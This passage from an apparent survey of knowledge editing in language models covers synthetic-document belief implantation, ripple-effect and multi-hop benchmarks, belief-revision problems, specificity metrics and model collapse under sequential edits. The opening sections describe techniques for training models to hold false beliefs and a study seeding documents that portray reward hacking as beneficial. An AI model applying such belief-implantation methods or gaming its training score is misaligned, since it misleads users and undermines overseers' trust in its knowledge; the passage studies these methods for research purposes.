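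Even these models seem to absorb claims without much regard for the words around them. In one experiment, every training document opened with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The warning weakened belief only in egregious facts, and even a list of the document's specific errors made little difference to the others. Implanting failed for all kinds of facts only when the researchers trained on conversations in which the model was instructed to pretend that the fact was true. So models edited with locate-then-edit methods are not the only ones that ignore the "not" in a statement.

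### Later tests of synthetic documents

Other groups have since found that the depth of these beliefs varies more than the first results suggested. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a post from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, describes models that recalled an implanted fact when asked but ignored it during tasks. Putting the prompts of the eventual test at the start of the training documents helped most, but it made some models much worse chat assistants. If a fact has to appear in nearly the same context where the model will need it, the model hasn't absorbed it very generally. The problem may be worse in smaller models.

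*What happens when you train models on false facts* used a probe to score related statements in two small Llama models. After training on false baking advice, the 8-billion-parameter model's score for the advice rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but its average score for statements that should have become more likely barely changed. After training on the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on location, scores for related statements rose by 0.16 and scores for their negations fell by 0.26, as they should. Each set had only 20 statements, so the difference between the two claims may be partly noise.

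*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a failure on a larger scale. Researchers generated about 56,000 documents describing a world where people had come to see reward hacking (gaming the score used in training) as helpful for AI safety. They wanted to stop models that learn to hack from misbehaving more widely, but the documents didn't prevent this. The result doesn't contradict the earlier successes, because changing a model's attitude to its own conduct is different from changing a fact such as a baking temperature.

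The most direct follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), reused several of the belief-depth tests on Qwen3-8B. Models trained on documents about a single fact again held it best under adversarial questions. Sutradhar and Roger also translated hidden states into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were common when the original model processed a false fact from its prompt, but rare when a model processed a false fact it had been trained on. This count therefore distinguished prompting from training, which the ordinary probe had failed to do.

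Training on one fact made the models much worse at telling real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, even though their scores on standard tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic hardly changed.

Sutradhar and Roger therefore tried to train one model that would accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They fine-tuned it on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by the fact it was about, and tested it on facts it had never seen. On simple questions, the share of answers that used the new fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The model also kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones.

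The 9% figure understates how well ordinary prompting works, because an answer that uses the fact but cites the prompt as its source counts as a failure. The trained model also backed down more often when challenged than models trained on a single fact. Further training not to mention the prompt narrowed the gap on some tests, but it rewarded almost exactly what the main measure counts, so the later scores are harder to trust.

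## Should one edit change the facts that follow from it?

A model that has taken in a new fact should also change its answers about whatever follows from it. In 2023 the footballer Lionel Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, which gives the edit

(Lionel Messi, team, Paris Saint-Germain → Inter Miami)

The league he plays in must now change from France's Ligue 1 to Major League Soccer. His country of residence will probably change too, but the edit doesn't guarantee it. His birthplace and his mother must stay the same.

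The Darrieux edit is harder to extend in this way, because the change never happened. If her mother tongue had been English, she might have grown up in England, or in France with English parents, and different facts would change in each case. A test of ripple effects needs a right answer to every question, so its designers have to settle such cases.

### Six kinds of consequence

Cohen and colleagues built the benchmark RippleEdits from Wikidata and divided its questions into six kinds. In their main example, the edit gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

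| Criterion | What the model should do after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Name Prince as a sibling of Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | Give Carminowe's profession when asked for the profession of Prince's sibling |
| Compositionality II | Name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince |
| Subject aliasing | Name Carminowe as a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson |
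| Preservation | Still name Tyka Nelson as a sibling of Prince |
| Relation specificity | Still give the same mother for Prince |

RippleEdits uses handwritten rules for 54 relations to work out the new answers, and it tests only facts within two steps of the edit. The paper's abstract gives the size as 5,000 edits, but the data section lists 4,000. Half of those are facts recently added to Wikidata, and the rest are false edits, 1,000 about random subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions.

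MEND, ROME and MEMIT averaged between 38% and 66% over the six criteria, depending on the model and the subset. They always scored above 86% on aliases. Their scores on logical generalization varied much more. ROME on GPT-J, for example, scored 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, which have more related facts to update. On GPT-2 XL, MEND was the best of the three at logical generalization (39%, against 27% for ROME) but the worst at both kinds of composition (17% and 14%, against 38% for ROME).

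A simple baseline that left the weights alone beat all the editing methods tested. It put the new fact in front of the question, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". On the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, this scored 29 points higher than ROME on average, and with GPT-3 it averaged between 78% and 90%. Logical generalization was still the weak point, with GPT-3 scoring 31% to 69%.

Some of those failures may be reasonable answers. Cohen and colleagues labelled 200 wrong answers that LLaMA gave with the edited fact in its prompt, and 71% were abstentions such as "unknown" or "a mystery". The scoring counts abstentions as errors, but "unknown" is sometimes the most sensible answer after a false edit that nobody has explained.

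The benchmark also scores only edits that succeeded, and only questions that the model could answer before the edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* points out that this makes comparisons unreliable, because each combination of model and editor is scored on its own set of questions. An editor that succeeds only on easy edits is scored only on the questions attached to those edits.

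### Chains of facts

MQuAKE, from Zhong and colleagues, tests longer chains. Each chain follows links from one entity to the next for two, three or four steps, within a part of Wikidata limited to 37 common relations and the most common entities. Each test changes at least one fact in a chain and updates the final answer to match. GPT-3.5 wrote the question for each chain in three wordings, and a model passes if it answers any of the three correctly. The benchmark has more than 9,000 chains with false edits and 1,868 with real changes over time.

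A two-step question of this kind is "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" If an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, the answer changes from the United Arab Emirates to France. If an edit instead moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, the answer becomes Spain.

After editing with MEMIT, GPT-J recalled 96.2% of the edited facts, but its accuracy on the chained questions fell from 40.5% to roughly 7%, with a similar drop for ROME. Zhong and colleagues got higher accuracy with MeLLo, which stores the edits outside the model. The model splits the question into steps, answers each one, and checks the answer against the stored edits before moving to the next step.

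*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation for ROME's failures. A model that answers without writing out its reasoning has to identify "Burj Khalifa" in its earlier layers and then look up the country in later ones. If ROME has written the new country into layer 5, the model may pass that layer before it has identified the building. Results on GPT-J fit this account. After edits at layer 5, the model answered 28.3% of questions correctly when the edit changed the first step, but only 3.9% when it changed the second. After edits at layer 20, the figures were 3.3% and 10.0%, respectively.

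He and colleagues then copied each edit into six layers between 5 and 20. Average accuracy across first-step and second-step edits rose from 16.1% to 31.6%. All of the gain came from second-step edits, where accuracy rose to 39.8%, while accuracy on first-step edits fell slightly. Their prompt discouraged written reasoning, so the problem may be smaller for a model that writes down "the tallest building is the Eiffel Tower" before looking up the country.

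MQuAKE is still in use, for example to test EngramEdit, but it contains many errors. In *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, a different group, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), audited the 3,000-question version that most later papers use. One edit in that version makes the actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen, while another question depends on his real citizenship. When researchers apply all 3,000 sets of edits at once, such conflicts give 998 questions a wrong reference answer. The audit's figure of 76% for the real-change questions applies only if researchers make 100 sets of edits and also test the unedited questions, which the original procedure did not do.

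Another 672 questions leave out a step in all three wordings. One is meant to ask for the religion of Albert Mohler's employer but asks only for Mohler's religion, so even a perfect edit of his employer would not produce the expected answer. These mistakes probably lowered the early scores somewhat, but they can't account for most of the fall from 40.5% to 7%. When edits are made for one question at a time, they don't contaminate other questions.

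### Newer tests and written rules

The original RippleEdits and MQuAKE results come from models that are now at least three years old. *UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, with 311,000 entries from 25 fields of knowledge. It sorts questions by whether the edit should change their answers. A question tests generality, which here covers both rewordings and consequences, if answering it requires the whole edited fact. It tests locality if it shares only part of that fact, or none of it. One question can combine several difficulties, such as an alias, a reversed relation and a chain of facts.

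These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt with worked examples. Locality means agreement with the unedited model, which scores 100 by definition.

| Editor | Edit success | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 51.8 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 75.8 | 51.4 | 95.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1 | 55.1 | 98.7 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 51.9 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 69.0 | 93.5 |
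| SERAC | 99.0 | 83.7 | 84.3 |
| IKE | 93.5 | 89.5 | 80.8 |

ROME and GRACE do not change the model's generality score, and AlphaEdit raises it by three points. The score before editing is high partly because the new facts are true, so the model already knows some of them. SERAC scores far higher, but it is a trained editor, and its generality dropped a lot when Chen and colleagues trained it on one field at a time.

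If an edit doesn't also change the facts that follow from it, one can work out those facts first and edit them too. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does this with logical rules. It searches Wikidata for paths that often connect the same pairs of entities as a given relation, then prompts the language model to check whether each resulting rule is generally true. One such rule is that the First Lady of the United States is the president's spouse. When an edit changes the president, ChainEdit prompts the model for the new president's spouse, then edits the president and the First Lady in one batch.

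On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised MEMIT's logical generalization on RippleEdits from 18.6% to 58.7%. Edit success fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because MEMIT works poorly when several edits share a subject. A variant that fixes this kept edit success at 98.2% and raised logical generalization to 61.5%. Results on composition questions hardly improved.

Dong and colleagues also checked whether models fail these tests because they lack the other facts involved. When they kept only questions whose intermediate facts the model knew, logical generalization without the rules stayed at 19.5%. When they put the intermediate facts in the prompt, it rose to 33.1%, and composition rose from 33.2% to 68.4%. So missing intermediate facts explain many of the composition failures, but models also fail to apply logical rules when they have the facts they need.

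ChainEdit's gain is real, but part of it comes from using rules that target the relations in RippleEdits and are drawn from the same knowledge base. ChainEdit also helps only where a rule exists. Another approach is to train the editor to propagate edits.

### One edit, several possible worlds

A rule doesn't always determine which fact should change after an edit. Dong and colleagues discuss the rule that siblings have the same father. If an edit makes Alice and Carol siblings, either Carol's father should change to match Alice's or Alice's should change to match Carol's, depending on who joined which family. ChainEdit can record both options, but a person or another system has to choose between them.

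RippleEdits has the same problem with Prince. In the example above, his mother must stay the same when he gains a sibling. But the paper also describes a rule that siblings have the same mother, under which Carminowe's mother would become Prince's. This may be a mistake in the description, but both readings are reasonable.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that the difficulty is general. Philosophers who study belief revision ask how a rational person should change their beliefs when they learn something new. Under a classical theory from 1985, the new set of beliefs must be consistent, and the person should give up the old beliefs that explain and inform the least. There is no accepted way to decide which beliefs those are. An edit request therefore specifies the model's new answer to one question but leaves open what else the model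 should believe. Six of the paper's twelve open problems concern this problem.

- *Background beliefs.* Two rational people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they started with different beliefs. To judge a model's conclusion, one has to know what it believed before the edit, and Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked.
- *Many possible worlds.* If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else.
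- *Complete corrigibility.* One might want to be able to change any belief in a model, however central. But if the moon were made of cheese, did the Apollo astronauts bring back cheese and call it rock?
- *Missing context.* "The Space Needle is in London" comes without a source or any evidence. The tower might have moved, or everyone might have been wrong about it all along.
- *Uncertain consequences.* Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the estimated chance that it is venomous, but even experts would disagree about how much.
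- *Vague facts.* CounterFact expects "actor" as Tom Hanks's profession, while a Google search lists 13 professions.

### Comparison with an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues built an artificial dataset for which they could calculate the right response to any edit. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about people and things from Wikidata, and set by hand which properties depend on which, such as a person's occupation depending on where they studied. They then trained a transformer with 83 million weights on the text until it had memorized over 90% of the 100,000 true facts.

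The ideal reasoner is a statistical model that reads the same text and counts. If $n_o$ is the number of times the text gives object $o$ for a subject $s$ and relation $r$, then

$$p(o \mid s, r) = \frac{1 + n_o}{\sum_{o'} (1 + n_{o'})}$$

For a dependent property such as occupation, it averages over the places where the person may have studied:

$$p(o_d \mid s, r_d) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid r_d, r_u, o_u)\; p(o_u \mid s, r_u)$$

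Here $r_u$ is the relation "educated at", $r_d$ is "occupation", and $o_u$ and $o_d$ are their possible objects. An edit counts as extra evidence, such as seeing the same sentence 1,000 more times. One edit adds evidence that the writer Grace Stone Coates studied at San Salvador University. The reasoner then changes her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, because graduates of that university usually become politicians in this world.

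Hase and colleagues made 5,000 such edits by fine-tuning the language model with a rank-one update. The model learned the edited sentence every time. When the dependent fact should also have changed, its answer matched the reasoner's only 1% of the time, compared with 97% before the edit. Its answers about other subjects barely changed. Both before and after the edits, the model broke basic rules of logic, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one.

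The 1% result is a less serious failure than it seems, because the formula predicts Coates's occupation only from her education and ignores every sentence that states it directly. That is correct in the artificial world, where each such sentence is a new random draw based on her education. But in the real world, someone who knew that Coates was a producer would not change their mind on hearing that she had gone to a different university. The experiment also used only one editing method on a very small model. Still, it shows that training on a new sentence didn't make this model revise the facts that depended on it, even though its training text contained the pattern linking them.

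### Two ways to define a correct edit

One response is to limit the task to facts whose consequences someone can list. This is easiest for real changes because, unlike false edits, they leave a record to check. After Messi's transfer, one can look up his new league and also less certain consequences, such as where he lives. UniEdit and the recent facts in RippleEdits have this advantage.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, try to make false edits more like real ones by adding the event behind them. An edit has consequences only in combination with old facts that stay true, which they call the deduction anchor. Suppose an edit says that Lyon is near Osaka. If no old facts stay, nothing follows about Lyon's country. If every old fact stays that doesn't directly contradict the edit, we can deduce both that Lyon is in France and that it is in Japan. Liu and colleagues prove formally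 that neither choice gives a consistent result for false edits of this kind.

Liu and colleagues also put such statements about a city's location in the prompts of several models and asked which country the city was in. The models' confidence fell, and it seemed to fall more in models that reason better. Lower confidence is the right reaction to a puzzling statement, though Liu and colleagues treat it as damage to the model's knowledge.

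Their benchmark uses GPT-3.5 to remove CounterFact edits that could not happen as future events, and to write a short account of how each remaining edit came about. Each edit has five questions, including at least one that the account does not settle, for which the expected answer is "I don't know". LLaMA2-7B-Chat answered related questions with more certainty when the prompt contained the account instead of the bare fact. This is a sensible repair, although the consequences of an edit now depend on the account GPT-3.5 happens to write.

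Other papers stipulate which answers are correct. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) instructs its automatic judge to treat the reference answers as authoritative and not to dispute them with real-world knowledge. Judges in different papers will then use the same standard for the benchmark's correct answers, but a model whose answers fit another equally plausible world still fails.

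Hase and colleagues instead judge an edit by whether the model's beliefs are coherent afterwards. This allows for uncertainty, and some checks, such as the rule about negation, don't need a list of right answers. But coherence alone doesn't determine whether Obama and Trudeau are both American or both Canadian. A single right answer requires specifying the reasoner's starting beliefs and which facts depend on which, and so far researchers have done that only for artificial worlds.

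The narrower approach is more useful for correcting real errors, because the corrections are true and their consequences are documented. For false edits, it would be fairer to score only the facts that strictly follow from the edit and to accept "unknown" for the rest.

### Why ripple tests and specificity tests conflict

A model scores well on a ripple test by changing its answers to related questions, and on a specificity test by keeping them. Making the same kind of edit stronger therefore tends to raise the first score and lower the second. When He and colleagues copied ROME's edits into six layers, accuracy on chains nearly doubled, but specificity on CounterFact fell from 76.3% to 17.0% and the model's text became very repetitive. The UniEdit table shows the same pattern. SERAC and IKE have the highest generality and the lowest locality, while GRACE has low generality and high locality.

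Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five editors on GPT-J using RippleEdits. On average, the edited model gave the new answer for 62.5% of the facts that should change, and 64.7% of the facts that should stay the same went from right to wrong. AlphaEdit correctly updated more of the facts that should change than MEMIT did (66.8% against 58.2%), but it also made more of the other facts wrong (71.2% against 65.9%), even though it is designed to protect them. It protects the directions that a sample of ordinary text uses and makes its changes in other directions. Other facts about the edited subject share almost the same key as the edit, so the edit changes them too.

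Huang and colleagues found that facts were more likely to go wrong the closer their keys were to the edited fact's key. Among facts that should change, however, moderately close keys were associated with better results, though very close keys could make results worse when the new answers differed. Their editor plans the target values for an edit and its consequences together, limits the changes most likely to affect facts that should stay the same, and rejects an edit if the planned values don't produce the intended answers. They report gains of at least 7% both on facts that should change and on facts that should stay the same.

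An editor that scores better on one measure therefore does not have to score worse on the other. GLAME, the editor from *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing*, had the best score on both measures in the same comparison, at 68.2% and 54.5%. It uses a knowledge graph to find the facts connected to an edit. ROME and MEMIT receive only the edit, which does not specify which of the subject's other facts should change with it.

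## How much else does an edit change?

An edit can also disturb facts about other subjects, and even a model's ability to do arithmetic or finish a sentence. Specificity tests are meant to reveal such damage, but the usual ones check very little of the model's output. For example, one CounterFact edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, and one of its neighbourhood prompts is "The native language of Montesquieu is". The edited model passes if it gives "French" a higher probability than "English". It would pass even if the edit lowered the probability of "French" from 90% to 2%, with "English" at 1% and most of the rest on "Latin".

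Each unrelated question in ZsRE has one correct answer and no alternative answer to compare it with. Researchers usually score the model on these questions by the share of the answer's tokens it predicts under teacher forcing.

### Mentioning the edited subject

CounterFact's neighbourhood questions never mention the subject of the edit, so they can miss errors that appear when a prompt does mention it. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found such errors after using ROME to edit GPT-2 medium to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. When the prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Related words such as "Vatican" also became more likely, and comparing the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome" can't detect this.

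In the altered CounterFact test, which puts the edited statement before each prompt, ROME left 33% of neighbouring facts intact on GPT-J, down from 79% in the original test. On GPT-2 XL, the share fell from 76% to 14% for ROME and from 77% to 32% for MEMIT. Editing doesn't account for the whole drop, since the unedited GPT-2 XL also fell from 78% to 52%. This is probably because a model that has just read a word such as "English" is more likely to repeat it.

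To separate the two effects, the group gave the same prompt to the model before and after the edit and compared the probabilities of every possible next token. If $P$ is the original model's prediction and $P^*$ the edited model's, the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_w P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

which is zero if the edit changed nothing. On GPT-J, adding the edited statement multiplied this divergence by about 5 for ROME and 11 for MEMIT, but only by 1.6 for constrained fine-tuning. MEMIT's divergence was still only about half of ROME's.

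This kind of leak is likely because attention blocks can copy the new value from the subject's last token to any later position. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) attributes the errors to excessive attention to the subject. In its tests, when a prompt was about a different property of the edited subject, a ROME-edited GPT-J gave the new object an average probability of 48.4% and the right answer 3.3%. When the prompt mentioned the subject before a question about something else, the probabilities were 24.9% and 10.5%.

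### Comparing a model with its earlier self

A low specificity score doesn't always mean that an edit did damage, because the model may not have known the answer before the edit. Liu and colleagues asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of ZsRE's specificity questions and had another model judge the replies. About 33% of the replies agreed with the dataset's answers. Even on those questions, the model matched the reference answer token for token 0.5% of the time, since there are many ways to phrase a correct reply.

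Teacher forcing has the opposite problem. The unedited model scored 40.6% on the questions it could answer and 37.6% on those it couldn't, so the score hardly depends on whether the model can answer the question. CounterFact's likelihood comparison is also lenient. The unedited model passed 97.6% of the questions it could answer and 81.2% of those it couldn't.

Liu and colleagues therefore drop the reference answers and measure how much the edit changes the model's own predictions. One measure is the KL divergence at the last token of the question. The other is easier to read. If $S_k(\theta)$ is the set of the $k$ most likely next tokens before the edit and $S_k(\theta^*)$ the set afterwards, the score is the overlap

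$$\frac{|S_k(\theta) \cap S_k(\theta^*)|}{k}$$

To check these measures, they made 2,000 MEMIT edits in a single batch and varied $\lambda$, MEMIT's weight on preserving old outputs. A smaller $\lambda$ should do more damage. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are in percent, and "same top token" is the overlap for $k = 1$.

| $\lambda$ | CounterFact, likelihood comparison | CounterFact, same top token | ZsRE, teacher forcing | ZsRE, same top token |
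|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3 | 100.0 | 38.5 | 100.0 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 86.5 | 42.2 | 56.0 |
| 15,000 (usual) | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 74.3 | 43.1 | 38.4 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

The usual scores barely change while the overlap falls steadily. On ZsRE, the teacher-forced score is higher after editing than before. At the standard setting, MEMIT changes the model's most likely token on more than half of ZsRE's unrelated questions.

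Some of that change may not be damage. Exact matches on the unrelated ZsRE questions rose from 0.2% to 5.2% at the usual setting, which suggests that 2,000 edits with short answers taught the model to answer other questions briefly too. The overlap counts a change of style as a loss, and it covers only the first token of a reply. The case against the likelihood comparison is also weaker on other models. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the comparison's score fell from 85.8% to 68.5% as $\lambda$ shrank, and it ranked the settings in the right order throughout.

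The new measures seem better for comparing editors. Liu and colleagues ranked ten editors on both datasets and computed Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. $\tau$ averaged 0.10 for the usual specificity scores and 0.82 for the new ones. For example, AlphaEdit and MEMIT are almost level on CounterFact's likelihood comparison, at 87.2% and 87.7%. On ZsRE, AlphaEdit scores two points higher than MEMIT with teacher forcing, but it preserved the top token on 32.6% of questions, compared with 46.0% for MEMIT.

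### Probability moved among the other words

Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, argue that some of this drift comes from the standard training loss. If a model assigns word $v$ the score $z_v$ before converting scores to probabilities, the loss for the new answer $o^*$ is

$$-\log p(o^*) = -z_{o^*} + \log\sum_v e^{z_v}$$

Training can reduce the loss by raising the score of "English" or by lowering the scores of other words, and the loss depends only on the resulting probability of "English". Suppose a model gives "French" 80%, "Breton" 15% and "English" 5%, and an edit raises "English" to 85%. Shrinking the other two in proportion leaves "French" at 12.6% and "Breton" at 2.4%. An update that leaves "French" at 1% and "Breton" at 14% has the same loss, but it reverses the order of two answers that weren't part of the edit. The loss also keeps falling as the probability of "English" rises,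 long after "English" has become the model's first choice.

KLOD changes the objective in three ways. It stops raising the new answer's probability once that reaches a set level, 85% in the main experiments. It also penalizes changes both in the relative probabilities of all the other words and in the model's predictions at earlier positions in the prompt.

After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, KLOD preserved 44.8% of predictions on unrelated prompts, while LocFT-BF, a similar fine-tuning method with the ordinary loss, preserved 1.9%. Both methods had edit success above 99% under teacher forcing. KLOD's generalization was lower, at 47.4% against 55.8%, but on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it did better on both generalization and preservation. So the choice of loss explains much of the damage from fine-tuning, though KLOD still changed more than half of the unrelated predictions on Llama.

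The paper calls this sequential editing, but KLOD and LocFT-BF train on all 3,000 edits together, in shuffled batches over several passes. The comparison between them is fair because both train this way, but neither method had to preserve earlier edits while making later ones.

### A thousand edits in a row

To imitate a maintainer correcting a model's errors as they turn up, Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits, each on top of the last, and scored the result as ordinary question answering. FT-M, their version of constrained fine-tuning, averaged 40.5% success over three models. The other editors averaged about 3%, and ROME, MEMIT and MEND scored 0.2% or less on every model. The paper's text gives the other editors' average as 9.3%, but its table shows that this figure includes FT-M.

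Average specificity on unrelated questions was little better, at 21.3%. Most of that average comes from GRACE, which scored 100% but got only about 2% of the edited answers right. FT-M's specificity ranged from 0.4% on Llama-3-8b to 20.4% on Mistral-7b.

Grouping the edits helped some editors and harmed others. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, probably because it can then solve for them jointly, while FT-M did best with one edit at a time. In Llama-3-8b, no batch size brought either above 30%. Yang and colleagues also split 100 edits into five batches and retested every earlier batch after each new one. With MEMIT, success on the first batch was high initially but fell sharply in later tests, and later batches had lower success even when first tested.

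### Loss of general abilities

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how editing affects abilities that have little to do with the edited facts. They applied CounterFact edits one after another and ran standard benchmarks as they went, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The figures are percentages for Llama-2-7B.

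| Edits | ROME, MMLU | ROME, GSM8K | MEMIT, MMLU | MEMIT, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9 | 14.4 | 45.9 | 14.4 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 14.9 | 45.8 | 14.4 |
| 50 | 27.0 | 4.2 | 45.7 | 15.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 44.3 | 9.9 |
| 500 | not reported | not reported | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Random guessing would score about 25% on MMLU, so a score near zero means the model no longer gives a usable answer. Li and colleagues found that badly damaged models returned empty strings or random characters.

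The decline is visible before that point. One problem describes a program with 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer in the third than in the second. The unedited model correctly gave the total as 366. After 50 ROME edits it answered 9, and after 50 MEMIT edits it answered 306, leaving out the first month.

Some of the study's other results are hard to trust. Its scores for GRACE fall to zero after 100 edits, although GRACE doesn't change the original weights and did no harm in Yang and colleagues' tests. In the study, MEND left Llama-2-7B's MMLU score intact through 1,000 edits, but Yang and colleagues measured 0% specificity for MEND on the chat version of the same model. The two groups probably ran these editors differently. Both found that ROME and MEMIT collapse within 1,000 single edits.

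Li and colleagues also report that a few dozen edits can make models less safe, as measured by tests of truthfulness and of recognizing toxic text. But many of the safety scores improved again at 100 edits, which the researchers attribute to the model breaking down.

### Why the damage compounds

One reason is that edits interfere with each other. Each locate-then-edit update shifts a layer's output for every key that resembles the edited one, including the keys of earlier edits. The original ROME and MEMIT objectives contain no term that protects earlier edits. Their summary of ordinary keys also goes out of date, because editing one layer changes the inputs to the layers above. Liu and colleagues note that researchers usually keep the summary from the unedited model to save computation.

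The other reason is that the edited weights keep growing. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* derives how this happens for the simplest update, which ignores the summary matrix. The size of a matrix here is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If an edit changes the output for key $k$ from $Wk$ to $v^*$, and so turns the matrix $W$ into $W'$, then

$$\|W'\|^2 - \|W\|^2 = \frac{\|v^*\|^2 - \|Wk\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

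The norm of the matrix therefore grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. For example, if $W$ is the two-by-two identity matrix, its squared norm is 2. Changing the output for $(1,0)$ from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ leaves the norm unchanged, but changing it to $(0,2)$ raises the squared norm to 5.

In practice, the new values tend to be longer than the old ones, and they get longer as the matrix grows, because the editor finds each one by adding a correction to the layer's current output, which already reflects the earlier growth. In the paper's measurements, the squared lengths of both old and new values rise roughly in line with $\|W\|^2$, and those of the new values rise faster. Each edit then multiplies the squared norm by a factor slightly above one, so the norm grows exponentially. At half a percent per edit, the squared norm would be about seven times as large after 400 edits.

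*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) explains why this harms the rest of the model. A transformer's final hidden state is the sum of all its blocks' outputs, so a few very large outputs outweigh the others. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, the norm of the edited matrices had roughly doubled with AlphaEdit and grown more than tenfold with MEMIT. Layer 8's feed-forward block's share of the total size of all the blocks' outputs rose from about 1% to 7% with AlphaEdit and to almost 40% with MEMIT. MEMIT's five edited layers together supplied 85%.

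Large outputs also help an edit succeed, because they override what other layers contribute. Gupta and colleagues found that editing methods make edits much stronger than necessary. The unedited Llama-3-8B recalled facts with an average probability of 49%, whereas a batch version of ROME gave its edited facts 99%. Weaker edits lasted better, at least in a long sequence. When the search for a target value stopped as soon as the new answer became the most likely one, AlphaEdit's success after 10,000 edits rose from 72.7% to 88.4%.

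### How far newer methods delay the collapse

AlphaEdit restricts each update to directions that ordinary text rarely uses. In the original paper's tests, general abilities hardly changed over 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan extended the test to 10,000 edits and found a gradual decline without a sudden collapse. They also found a shared drop at around 5,000 edits, from which GPT-J almost fully recovered.

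Other tests are less favourable. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured how much 2,000 sequential edits changed the outputs that AlphaEdit is supposed to preserve. The changes grew steadily and were often larger than MEMIT's, because the directions AlphaEdit protects are only approximate. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, AlphaEdit collapsed on Llama-3-8B after about 4,000 edits, compared with 400 for MEMIT.

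Batch size may help explain why these results differ. The collapse at 4,000 edits came from making one edit at a time, which means 4,000 changes to the weights. AlphaEdit usually makes 100 edits per change, so 10,000 edits would need only 100 changes. The number of edits is a poor measure of durability without the batch size.

Several later methods limit growth directly. Gupta and colleagues' ENCORE combines early stopping with a penalty on the size of the weight change, and kept benchmark scores close to the original model's through 10,000 edits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* presents Norm-Anchor Scaling, which rescales every target value to a fixed length measured on the unedited model. The table gives edit success in percent after all the edits in each dataset were made one at a time (20,877 for CounterFact and 19,086 for ZsRE).

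| Model | AlphaEdit, CounterFact | Norm-Anchor Scaling, CounterFact | AlphaEdit, ZsRE | Norm-Anchor Scaling, ZsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66.3 | 98.0 | 22.3 | 93.2 |
| GPT-J | 62.7 | 98.7 | 86.1 | 92.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.6 | 90.4 | 97.3 | 96.8 |

Fixing the length barely affected the success of single edits, so weaker edits alone don't explain why the method lasts longer. But CounterFact specificity on Llama-3-8B still fell from 89.8% before editing to 60.4%, and ENCORE's was 60.1% after half as many edits. Norm growth is probably not the whole problem, because adding the fixed length to MEMIT delayed its collapse only from 400 edits to 1,500.

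Researchers have proposed other explanations and remedies.

- *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* links the loss of ability to distortion of the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly. Its method protects those directions, and the paper tests it on up to 20,000 edits.
- *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) multiplies the weights by a rotation instead of adding to them. A rotation can't change the norm, though that alone doesn't guarantee that it preserves old facts.
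- *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) finds that the editors that survive long sequences share a normalization step.

### Does the damage depend on the model?

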